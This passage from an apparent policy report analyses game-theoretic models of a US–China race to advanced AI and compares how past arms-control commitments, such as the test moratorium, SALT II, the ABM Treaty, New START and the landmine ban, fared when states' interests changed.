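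The notice period defends against outsiders, but it works less well when a member's own interests change. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A leading state could give four months' notice and still be ahead when it resumed training, unless its rival made unusual progress in the meantime. A longer notice period would protect the rival better but leave both of them more exposed to the outsider. It might also backfire because, as Finke notes, a member with too little freedom to leave is more likely to violate the agreement, and in this scenario little would stop it.

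If an agreement has a fixed term, developers who are confident that it will lapse can spend its last year buying chips and preparing for larger training runs. States would also have less reason to cooperate as the end date approached, as in any repeated game with a known end. The possibility of renewal helps only as long as both sides believe it could happen.

Unlike the other arrangements, however, the treaty would let a government with a safety breakthrough take its new method to the organisation and ask the members to raise the cap for everyone. If the method worked and the others could use it too, all of them might gain. The rival might still refuse because it doubted the method or because a higher cap would favour the country already ahead. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a smaller group of members approve the next phase, but two AI powers would each insist on belonging to that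 group.

The government could then wait for the five years to end, give notice, or start training in secret. If it gave notice, it would have trouble describing a success in its own laboratories as a threat to its supreme interests, though no one could overrule that claim. In the earlier example, a legal penalty of 2 would not stop it from training in secret if it valued a head start at more than 12.

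## Whether the race to advanced AI is a problem of trust or of temptation

A penalty for breaking an AI agreement matters only if some government would otherwise gain by breaking it. In an assurance game, where both sides most want mutual restraint, trust may be enough to sustain it. In a prisoner's dilemma trust is not enough, because a state would still race even if it were certain that its rival would not. Scholars who have modelled the AI race disagree about which game it is.

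### How sure a state must be of its rival

Suppose each of two AI powers values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 2 and restraining alone at 0. Let p be the probability, in one government's estimate, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1−p). Holding back is at least as good if

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1−p), which gives p ≥ 2/3.

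A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60% will therefore race, although it would like nothing better than for both to stop. In the letters of the earlier examples (R for mutual restraint, T for racing alone, P for mutual racing, S for restraining alone), the threshold is

p ≥ (P−S) / ((P−S) + (R−T)).

If being left behind looked catastrophic, so that S were −4 instead of 0, the threshold would rise from 2/3 to 6/7. Fear of losing can lead two governments to race, even though it cannot by itself turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma, which would require T to exceed R.

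Different events would change p by very different amounts. Suppose p starts at 60%, and the government's satellites then show that the rival has stopped work on a huge data centre. The government thinks this is 80% likely if the rival is holding back and 40% likely if the rival is racing somewhere else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, raises p to 75%, so the government holds back. A speech in favour of caution would raise p much less. If a restrained rival would give one 95% of the time and a racing rival 90%, p would only reach 61%. The discovery of an undeclared data centre would lower p, and so might an election won on a promise to beat the other side.

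### Why danger might make restraint the first choice

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main premise of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that rivals would therefore have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow the government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

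Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. Under these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they believe verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. They also doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. If they are right, a treaty would help mainly by letting each side see that the other was complying, and its legal penalties would hardly matter.

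Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it builds, even though it is 80% sure that China would hold back if it did the same.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates when a state is no longer tempted to build advanced AI while its rival holds back. Let V be the value of winning with the AI under control, D the harm from losing control, and q the probability of losing it. If nobody builds, each state gets 0. A state whose rival holds back gains by building only if (1−q)V > qD, so restraint is better once q exceeds V/(V+D). That threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times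 as bad. One commenter replied that leaders might value winning more than this suggests, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

### Four outcomes in one model

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams can speed up by skimping on safety, and knowing more about a rival's progress can make them skimp more. They assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy.

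Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and the result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard, with 0 for exact parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1−W, so it gets nothing when W is 1.
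- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states. A safe win counts as 1, and C can be far larger.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a given lead decides who wins.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if the state that builds superintelligence first has raced, and no risk if it has paused. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The pause is also temporary, since one state eventually builds superintelligence even when both pause. The model doesn't cover a permanent ban, under which neither state would build it.

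Four outcomes are possible. Both states pause in the outcome called harmony, and both race in preemption. In the trust outcome, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so each state does what it expects the other to do. In subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

The appendix has formulas for the boundaries between them. If two evenly matched states both pause, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, so racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 when C is below 1.59. Above that, neither state wants to break a mutual pause, but each would still race against a racing rival until C reaches 8.86. Putting the model's payoffs into the formula for p shows how much trust each state needs.

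| Cost of losing control (C) | Stable outcome | How likely the rival's pause must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both race | no probability is high enough |
| 2 | both pause or both race | 79% |
| 3 | both pause or both race | 48% |
| 6 | both pause or both race | 13% |
| 9 | both pause | any probability will do |

If one state has a lead of 0.2, it wins 88% of the time when both states race or both pause. Once C passes 1.35, this frontrunner will pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.56, because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. At a C of 3, the lead therefore turns a problem of trust into one of subversion, in which the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses. At a C of 6, the lead removes the need for trust, because the laggard can count on the frontrunner to pause and then prefers to pause too.

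The boundaries also depend on the other quantities. If W falls to 0.7, perhaps because the winner would share some of the benefits, the two thresholds at parity drop from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. If σ doubles to 0.2, they drop to 0.76 and 2.16, because states that are unsure whether a sprint would succeed have less reason to start one.

Roussel and colleagues find that preemption is most likely when rivals are nearly even. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the closer the race, the stronger the case for a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to call it off. The two claims are compatible because an even race makes a truce more valuable but also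 makes breaking it more tempting. In the model, breaking a mutual pause raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but a frontrunner's only from 88% to 97%.

None of these models uses measured payoffs. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and they cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park later that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but it does not show whether any cabinet would put C at 1 or at 6. In the table, racing is certain when C is 1, while a pause needs very little trust when C is 6.

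### If the first to arrive ends the game

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race. He argues that a state only months behind might never catch up, which makes a sudden breakout too tempting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this argument in order to dispute it. The post also quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who points out that a country under nuclear attack can fire back, but a country that has lost to a rival's superintelligence cannot build its own in reply.

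Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put the temptation into a formula. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. One of two countries will build it first and get A, while the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an extra cost, c. A careful country facing one that accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore pays if

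(0.5−x)(A−B) > c.

If coming first is worth 80 more than coming second and x is 0.2, the left side is 24. If c is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is higher, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks such as misuse to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

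Repeated dealings can sustain restraint in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma if states value the future enough. But AGI arrives only once, and in this model its arrival ends the game. In the earlier example, each round is worth 6 to a state under mutual restraint, 2 under mutual racing and 11 if it races alone. Suppose c is 4 and a single breach ends restraint for good. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, a state that breaks away gains 10.5 but loses 40 through lost cooperation and added risk, so it complies. If the chance is 50%, it gains 16.5 and loses only 8, because few rounds are likely to remain in which the other side could punish it. Restraint is therefore likely to fail just when AGI seems close.

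### Doubts about a decisive lead

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether reaching advanced AI first would give a state a decisive advantage. If progress is fairly continuous, the most advanced AI might easily defeat a rival fifteen steps behind it but not a rival just one step behind. A large lead would also be hard to keep, because rivals can copy a model's behaviour through ordinary access to it, and no leading laboratory could reliably stop a determined state from stealing the model itself. A rival facing permanent defeat might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Very rapid progress could still open a wide gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no state would have the advantage.

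They trace the effect of these doubts through four payoff tables. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, with 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. The second lowers mutual racing to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race. The third lowers racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about a decisive advantage. Racing alone then only equals mutual restraint, so a state would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before it did the same. The fourth raises mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would bring benefits of its own, and only this change produces a real assurance game. Restraint is then the better choice if the probability that the rival will hold back is above one-third. They ask readers to rely on the order of the payoffs and not on the exact numbers, but the order depends on how large the benefits of cooperation are.

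If nobody can win outright, states have time to respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Once the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. Under pacing, tied firms keep level with safety research, and a firm that gets too far ahead stops and waits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on the firms' expectations.

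In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two tied firms both do better by pacing than by racing forever once the danger passes a certain level. If a year of racing would raise both firms' profits by about 10%, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, that level is a 5% risk of disaster a year. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can keep new systems secret for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But profits in the model rise smoothly with capability, so it gives little reason to expect restraint if a small lead could become permanent.

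### What the rival believes

A state responds to what it thinks its rival will do, and it may be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that expecting a race can cause one, since a state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to join in. In mid-2025 they saw no full race to AGI under way and cited research that found no good evidence that China was pursuing one. Governments may also read a company's work as state policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

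Patell and Guest study a narrower kind of restraint. They ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which would give them less reason to attack first. One obstacle is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Another is that a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

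Spending money alone would not prove good faith. Suppose a government planned to dominate its rivals and expected to gain 100 by doing so. It would pay 10 now to look harmless as willingly as a government that meant no harm, because both want to avoid being attacked. A signal is more convincing if a government loses more by breaking its word than by keeping it. A public promise puts reputation at stake, and a treaty would presumably put more at stake, but Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could restrain a state that no longer needed the others. They have more hope for a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its commitment. In this example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 100, and still be worth that much after the balance of power had shifted.

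More speculatively, a state could make the forbidden act impossible. Developers could try to build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that refused to help violate another country's sovereignty. But nobody can yet make such refusals fully reliable, and a rival would also need proof that no secret system lacked them. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several imperfect measures with regular diplomacy. Rivals need less reassurance if they are already unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse one.

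A promise to pause is easier to demonstrate than a promise about how a far more powerful state would behave later, because a rival can look for large training runs now. But reassurance works only while both sides still prefer mutual restraint. Suppose the two evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model are both pausing with C at 3, and one government then comes to fear accidents less, lowering its C to 1. Racing alone is now worth 0.57 to it, compared with 0.50 for the mutual pause, so no evidence of its rival's good faith will keep it from racing. The rival, still at 3, races too once it expects this. A penalty of just over 0.07 would keep the first government in the pause as long as its rival also paused. But a safe win is worth 1 in the model, so the penalty would have to equal about 7% of the value of technological supremacy over the other state.

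## What happened to arms restraint when interests shifted

The history of arms control provides a test of these models, because governments have several times promised to hold back from a weapon and later wanted it more. Some had signed treaties, while others had only said they would hold back as long as their rivals did.

A state breaches a treaty if it breaks the treaty's rules while still bound by them. It leaves lawfully if it follows the treaty's withdrawal procedure or the treaty's term runs out. A government that abandons a non-binding commitment may be breaking its word, but it is not breaking the law.

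### The test moratorium of 1958–61

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The suspension would begin at the end of October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice in early November and then stopped. The three governments had no signed agreement and no agreed inspections.

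Refraining from nuclear tests was fairly easy at first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all hurried through a series of tests before their pause began, and people in many countries feared radioactive fallout. Eisenhower let the American promise lapse at the end of 1959, but said the United States would give notice before testing again. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. In February 1960 France, which had made no promise, exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara.

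By the summer of 1961 Khrushchev was confronting the United States over Berlin, and Soviet designers had new weapons to test. In July he told weapons scientists that tests would resume, overruling an objection from the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August and exploded a bomb on 1 September. The series that followed included the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April.

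The moratorium lasted almost three years, then ended within months of the change in Soviet interests. By preparing in secret, the Soviet Union gained the advantage of moving first, which is T in the formula for repeated dealings. President Kennedy said in 1962 that the United States had learned never again to offer a moratorium without inspections.

In 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests, and none of them has tested in the atmosphere since. But the treaty restricted them less than the moratorium had, because it let them keep testing underground, which they did for nearly thirty years. Its record therefore doesn't show that a treaty as strict as the moratorium would have held.

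### The SALT II limits under Reagan

SALT II at first allowed each side up to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be missiles with several warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The American government's view of the treaty changed when Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against it, became president in 1981. He still promised to observe the limits for as long as Moscow did. Guzman and Meyer find it hard to say whether that promise was soft law or merely a political position.

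The Reagan administration had practical reasons to keep to limits it disliked. Without them, the Soviet Union could probably have expanded its arsenal faster than the United States, since its largest missile could carry more than the ten warheads that SALT II allowed. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and many members of Congress and allied governments wanted the limits to stay. In 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle an older missile submarine to make room under the limits for a new one, although by then his administration was accusing Moscow of violating the treaty with a new missile and encrypted test data.

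In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. That November it put cruise missiles on one more bomber than the limits allowed. Moscow said it would keep to the limits for the time being, and no sudden build-up followed.

The two sides observed the limits for about seven years after signing, including almost a year after the treaty would have expired had it ever taken effect. The limits had no legal force, but they survived the arrival of a hostile government. There was little temptation to break them, however, because compliance mostly meant retiring old weapons somewhat early. The administration abandoned the limits as newer weapons made compliance harder.

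### The halt in nuclear testing since the 1990s

The current halt in explosive testing has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That year the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Nine have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than twelve took place in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed the treaty, carried out nearly all of these recent tests.

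The signatures give the halt some legal backing even though the treaty is not in force. But the halt has not become customary international law, because the great powers reserve the right to end their national moratoriums.

Restraint has also suited the United States, which conducted more than half of all nuclear explosions, while China has conducted only 45. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports specialists' view that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. An American government that wanted better weapons might therefore still prefer that nobody tested, as long as it believed the others were holding back.

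In October 2025 President Trump cited other countries' testing programmes and announced an order to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. Days later President Putin asked Russian officials for proposals on a possible resumption of testing.

In 2026 the United States made its accusations more specific, alleging that China had set off a very low-yield nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used "decoupling", which means muffling the shock, usually by exploding the device in a large underground cavity. RFE/RL reported that China denied breaking its moratorium. The United States also accused Russia of testing, which Russia denies.

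Outsiders cannot determine whether the 2020 event was a nuclear explosion. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the seismic data inconclusive. The treaty allows short-notice inspections that might help, but only once it is in force. Its monitoring network already operates and works better than the negotiators expected, but it may miss a very small nuclear explosion or fail to distinguish one from a chemical blast.

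The order has not yet led to an American nuclear explosion. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told a Senate committee that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He said officials had not discussed atmospheric tests, but he did not rule out underground ones, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). In September the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives under the Nevada desert to improve its ability to detect other countries' low-yield tests. In November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said Russia still observed its moratorium but would respond if another country tested, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026).

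The halt has continued for more than a year after a presidential order to end it. Some of that time may reflect slow preparation rather than restraint. American officials have previously estimated that a simple underground test would take six to ten months to arrange, and a fully instrumented one two to three years.

The norm could also weaken without a large explosion. Yeaw explained that "equal basis" meant the United States would keep to zero yield only if others did, not that it would return to the huge atmospheric tests of the Cold War. Zero is an obvious focal point, like Schelling's rule of no poison gas, but it is hard to check at the smallest yields. Governments have stretched the zero-yield limit before. During the 1958–61 moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran dozens of experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which Eisenhower's government did not count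 as weapons tests.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, and in 1974 they lowered the limit to one. Both understood that defences on one side would push the other to build more missiles. American interests began to change in March 1983, when Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete.

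The administration's attempt to reinterpret the treaty failed, largely because Congress controlled the money for tests. The treaty clearly mattered in that dispute, but it is hard to say how much. Many members of Congress who defended the older reading also thought Reagan's plan was unworkable or dangerous, so the treaty gave them a legal argument for a position they might have taken anyway.

The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was breaching the treaty. In 1983 American satellites found it building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide a missile defence. Soviet officials insisted for years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the government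 agreed to tear the radar down.

Without the treaty's rule on location, the United States would have had much less to object to. The Soviet Union also admitted the breach at a time when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations and Washington had said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the matter was resolved. The rule made the breach clear, but the Soviet Union corrected it only when the breach was blocking something it wanted.

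By the end of the 1990s the Soviet Union no longer existed, Russia was much weaker, and American politicians worried about missiles from North Korea. President George W. Bush came to office in 2001 determined to build missile defences that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. That October the Pentagon postponed some tracking tests because they might have violated the treaty. In December Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia's main legal response was to declare itself no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never taken effect.

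The United States left the treaty lawfully and took care not to breach it before its withdrawal took effect. The law affected when the United States could run certain tests and how much warning Russia got. It did not keep the United States in the treaty once Russia could do little in response, which is roughly what Goldsmith and Posner would predict after a shift in relative power.

### New START, with and without its legal force

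New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons under the treaty. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

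Russia's view of the New START treaty changed with its war in Ukraine. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. Russia stopped sending data on its forces but said it would respect the numerical limits.

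Whether Russia's suspension of the treaty was a breach is disputed. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, but Russia did not withdraw. It relied on two grounds in treaty law, a violation by the other side and changed circumstances, according to Kommersant's *Гатилов*. Among other things, Moscow cited Ukrainian attacks on its strategic bomber bases, which it said NATO specialists had assisted. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and announced countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Russia's reasons seem unlikely to have met the strict legal tests, but no court had jurisdiction to decide. Each government then withheld its data from the other.

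The limits on warheads were followed better than the rules on inspections and data. American officials found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits after the suspension, though they thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that they based this on satellites and other national intelligence, without inspections.

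New START had already used its only extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had proposed the previous September that both sides keep to the main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. Negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. The next day DiNanno rejected further adherence to the treaty because it left out many Russian weapons and all of China's (The Washington Times, 2026).

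Russia's position moved the other way. Just before the treaty expired, its foreign ministry said the parties were no longer bound by any of its obligations. A week later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits* (2026) describes this as a retreat from the ministry's position. The Kremlin's spokesman said that in nuclear matters Russia would be "guided primarily by its national interests".

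Those interests may be enough to keep the limits in place for a while, because each side could respond to a build-up by the other. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could put weapons on its bombers within days or weeks, and realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both did everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, and each would face hundreds more weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia might add warheads faster if the United States started such a race.

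Neither Russia nor the United States appears to have started building past the limits. In May, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) still treated a Russian move past them as hypothetical. In July, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich told the news outlet NSN (*Напоминание триады*) that the United States would probably enlarge its arsenal but had not yet decided to. Without inspections or data exchanges, though, a small excess on either side could go unnoticed.

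Hopes for a formal replacement have faded. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, published in October, found no treaty, tacit understanding or negotiation on strategic arms limits between the two countries. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, issued a declaration in Shenzhen that promised dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration set no timetable and did not mention arms-reduction talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

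On 5 December, Lavrov said that reviving the old agreements would hardly be useful and that Russia had to reassess the situation in light of French plans for nuclear deterrence in Europe, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026). He was answering a question about lapsed treaties, not Russia's own moratorium. But the one-year period in Putin's original offer ends in February 2027, and Russia's reasons for keeping to the limits may be weakening.

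### Landmines on the Russian border

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines shows what can happen when a treaty does not bind the rival its members fear. Russia never joined, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland did. Finland did not join until 2012, and then destroyed about a million mines. These countries were not giving up mines in exchange for Russian restraint; they joined partly because mines kill and maim civilians long after a war ends, and partly because their European partners had joined.

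Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the ban on anti-personnel mines look much riskier. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the convention, arguing that they might need mines to slow an attack. The convention required an explanation and six months' notice, and all five followed the procedure. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, perhaps because it was more committed to the ban or felt less need for mines.

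Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under the convention, a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war is over. In July 2025 it instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation, and several members objected that the convention did not allow this. The drafters had written the withdrawal rule for the time when a government would most want mines. The rule did not stop Ukraine from using them and only made that use much harder to defend as lawful.

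The ban still constrained the states that left. They had destroyed their stocks of mines, so they had to make or buy new ones, which takes longer than giving notice. A treaty that makes members dismantle a capability can delay them in rebuilding it even after they leave, and an AI agreement that closed data centres could cause the same kind of delay.

### Comparing the cases

| Commitment | Form | Change of interest | Restraint after the change | How it ended |
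|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | parallel promises | Berlin crisis and new Soviet designs, 1961 | about three months | open resumption after secret preparation |
| SALT II limits | unratified treaty | Reagan's election | nearly six years | announcement, then US excess |
| Halt in testing | treaty not in force, national moratoriums | US order to test, October 2025 | over a year so far | has not ended |
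| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | treaty in force | US plans for missile defence, 1983 | nineteen years | lawful withdrawal |
| New START limits | treaty in force until February 2026 | war in Ukraine, 2022 | over four years, with a possible small excess | treaty expired, limits apparently still kept |
| Landmine ban (five states) | treaty in force | war in Ukraine, 2022 | nearly four years | lawful withdrawal |

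By these dates, restraint usually lasted longer when a treaty was in force, but the result depends heavily on when you think interests changed. If the important change for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was Bush's arrival in office rather than Reagan's speech, the treaty lasted seventeen months after the change instead of nineteen years. The SALT II limits, which had no legal force, would then have lasted longer after interests changed than the treaty did.

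Legal form made a clearer difference to how states left. The United States in 2001 and the five European states in 2025 gave six months' notice and remained bound during that time, whereas the Soviet Union in 1961 gave a day or two. But Reagan announced the end of SALT II observance six months before exceeding the limits, although he had no duty to do so, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START instead of using the treaty's lawful means of withdrawal.

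Governments chose whether to make each commitment binding, which weakens the comparison. They may leave a commitment informal because they expect it to be easy to keep, which would make informal restraint look sturdier than it is. Or they may do so because they cannot agree on inspections, as in 1958, which would make it look weaker than it is. SALT II and the test ban help with this problem because their negotiators meant them to be binding, but failed ratifications left them without full legal force. However, legislators' choices can also bias the comparison. Many of the senators who voted down the test ban in 1999 doubted that the United States could catch others cheating, and that doubt is now the main threat to the halt in testing.

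Differences in verification cause a similar problem. Satellites could count the launchers that SALT II covered, but neither side had a reliable way to see test preparations in 1961. Inspectors at the test sites might have given the United States months to prepare, even if the moratorium had no more legal force.

New START allows a closer comparison, because the countries and weapons stayed the same while the arrangement changed. Inspections ended in 2020, data exchange ended in 2023 and the treaty lost its legal force in 2026, yet the limits on warheads seem to have roughly held each time. This suggests that by the end the limits depended more on each side's ability to respond than on the treaty. The treaty may still have contributed much to restraint earlier, since it set the numbers that both governments now use and planned their forces around. Ten months without it is also a short test,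 since adding warheads just to submarines takes many months.

None of these governments gave up a weapon that it expected to end its rivalry permanently, as a government might expect superintelligence to do. Reagan's missile defence was the closest case, and there scepticism in Congress and technology that was far from ready helped the ABM Treaty hold.

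## Whether legal form changes what states do, in the statistics

Six arms commitments are too few to separate the effect of legal form from the effects of their other differences. For more cases, researchers have studied fields such as money, war and the environment, where many governments have been under the same rule for decades. But a larger sample does not solve the main problem with the arms cases, which is that governments choose what to promise and whether to make it binding.

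### Easy promises

In the early 1990s the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaties even though almost nobody punishes breaches. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or unforeseen economic and social change, and recommended consultation and financial help over penalties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need to rehearse. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut none. The musicians make few mistakes in either, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States can similarly achieve high compliance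 by signing only treaties they expect to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far its members must depart from what they would have done without it.

Some treaties with excellent compliance required states to change very little. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, according to *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000). The Kyoto Protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2014) uses this example but also argues that a treaty can be effective even when a state doesn't fully comply. A state that promises to cut pollution by 20% and manages only 15% has broken its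 promise, yet the treaty may be the only reason it cut anything.

An example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 50 of 100 states are keen on a rule and follow it 90% of the time, that the other 50 are reluctant and follow it 20% of the time, and that signing a treaty changes nobody's behaviour. If 40 keen states and 10 reluctant ones sign, the signatories follow the rule 76% of the time and the others only 34%. The treaty seems to raise compliance by 42 percentage points, although it has had no effect.

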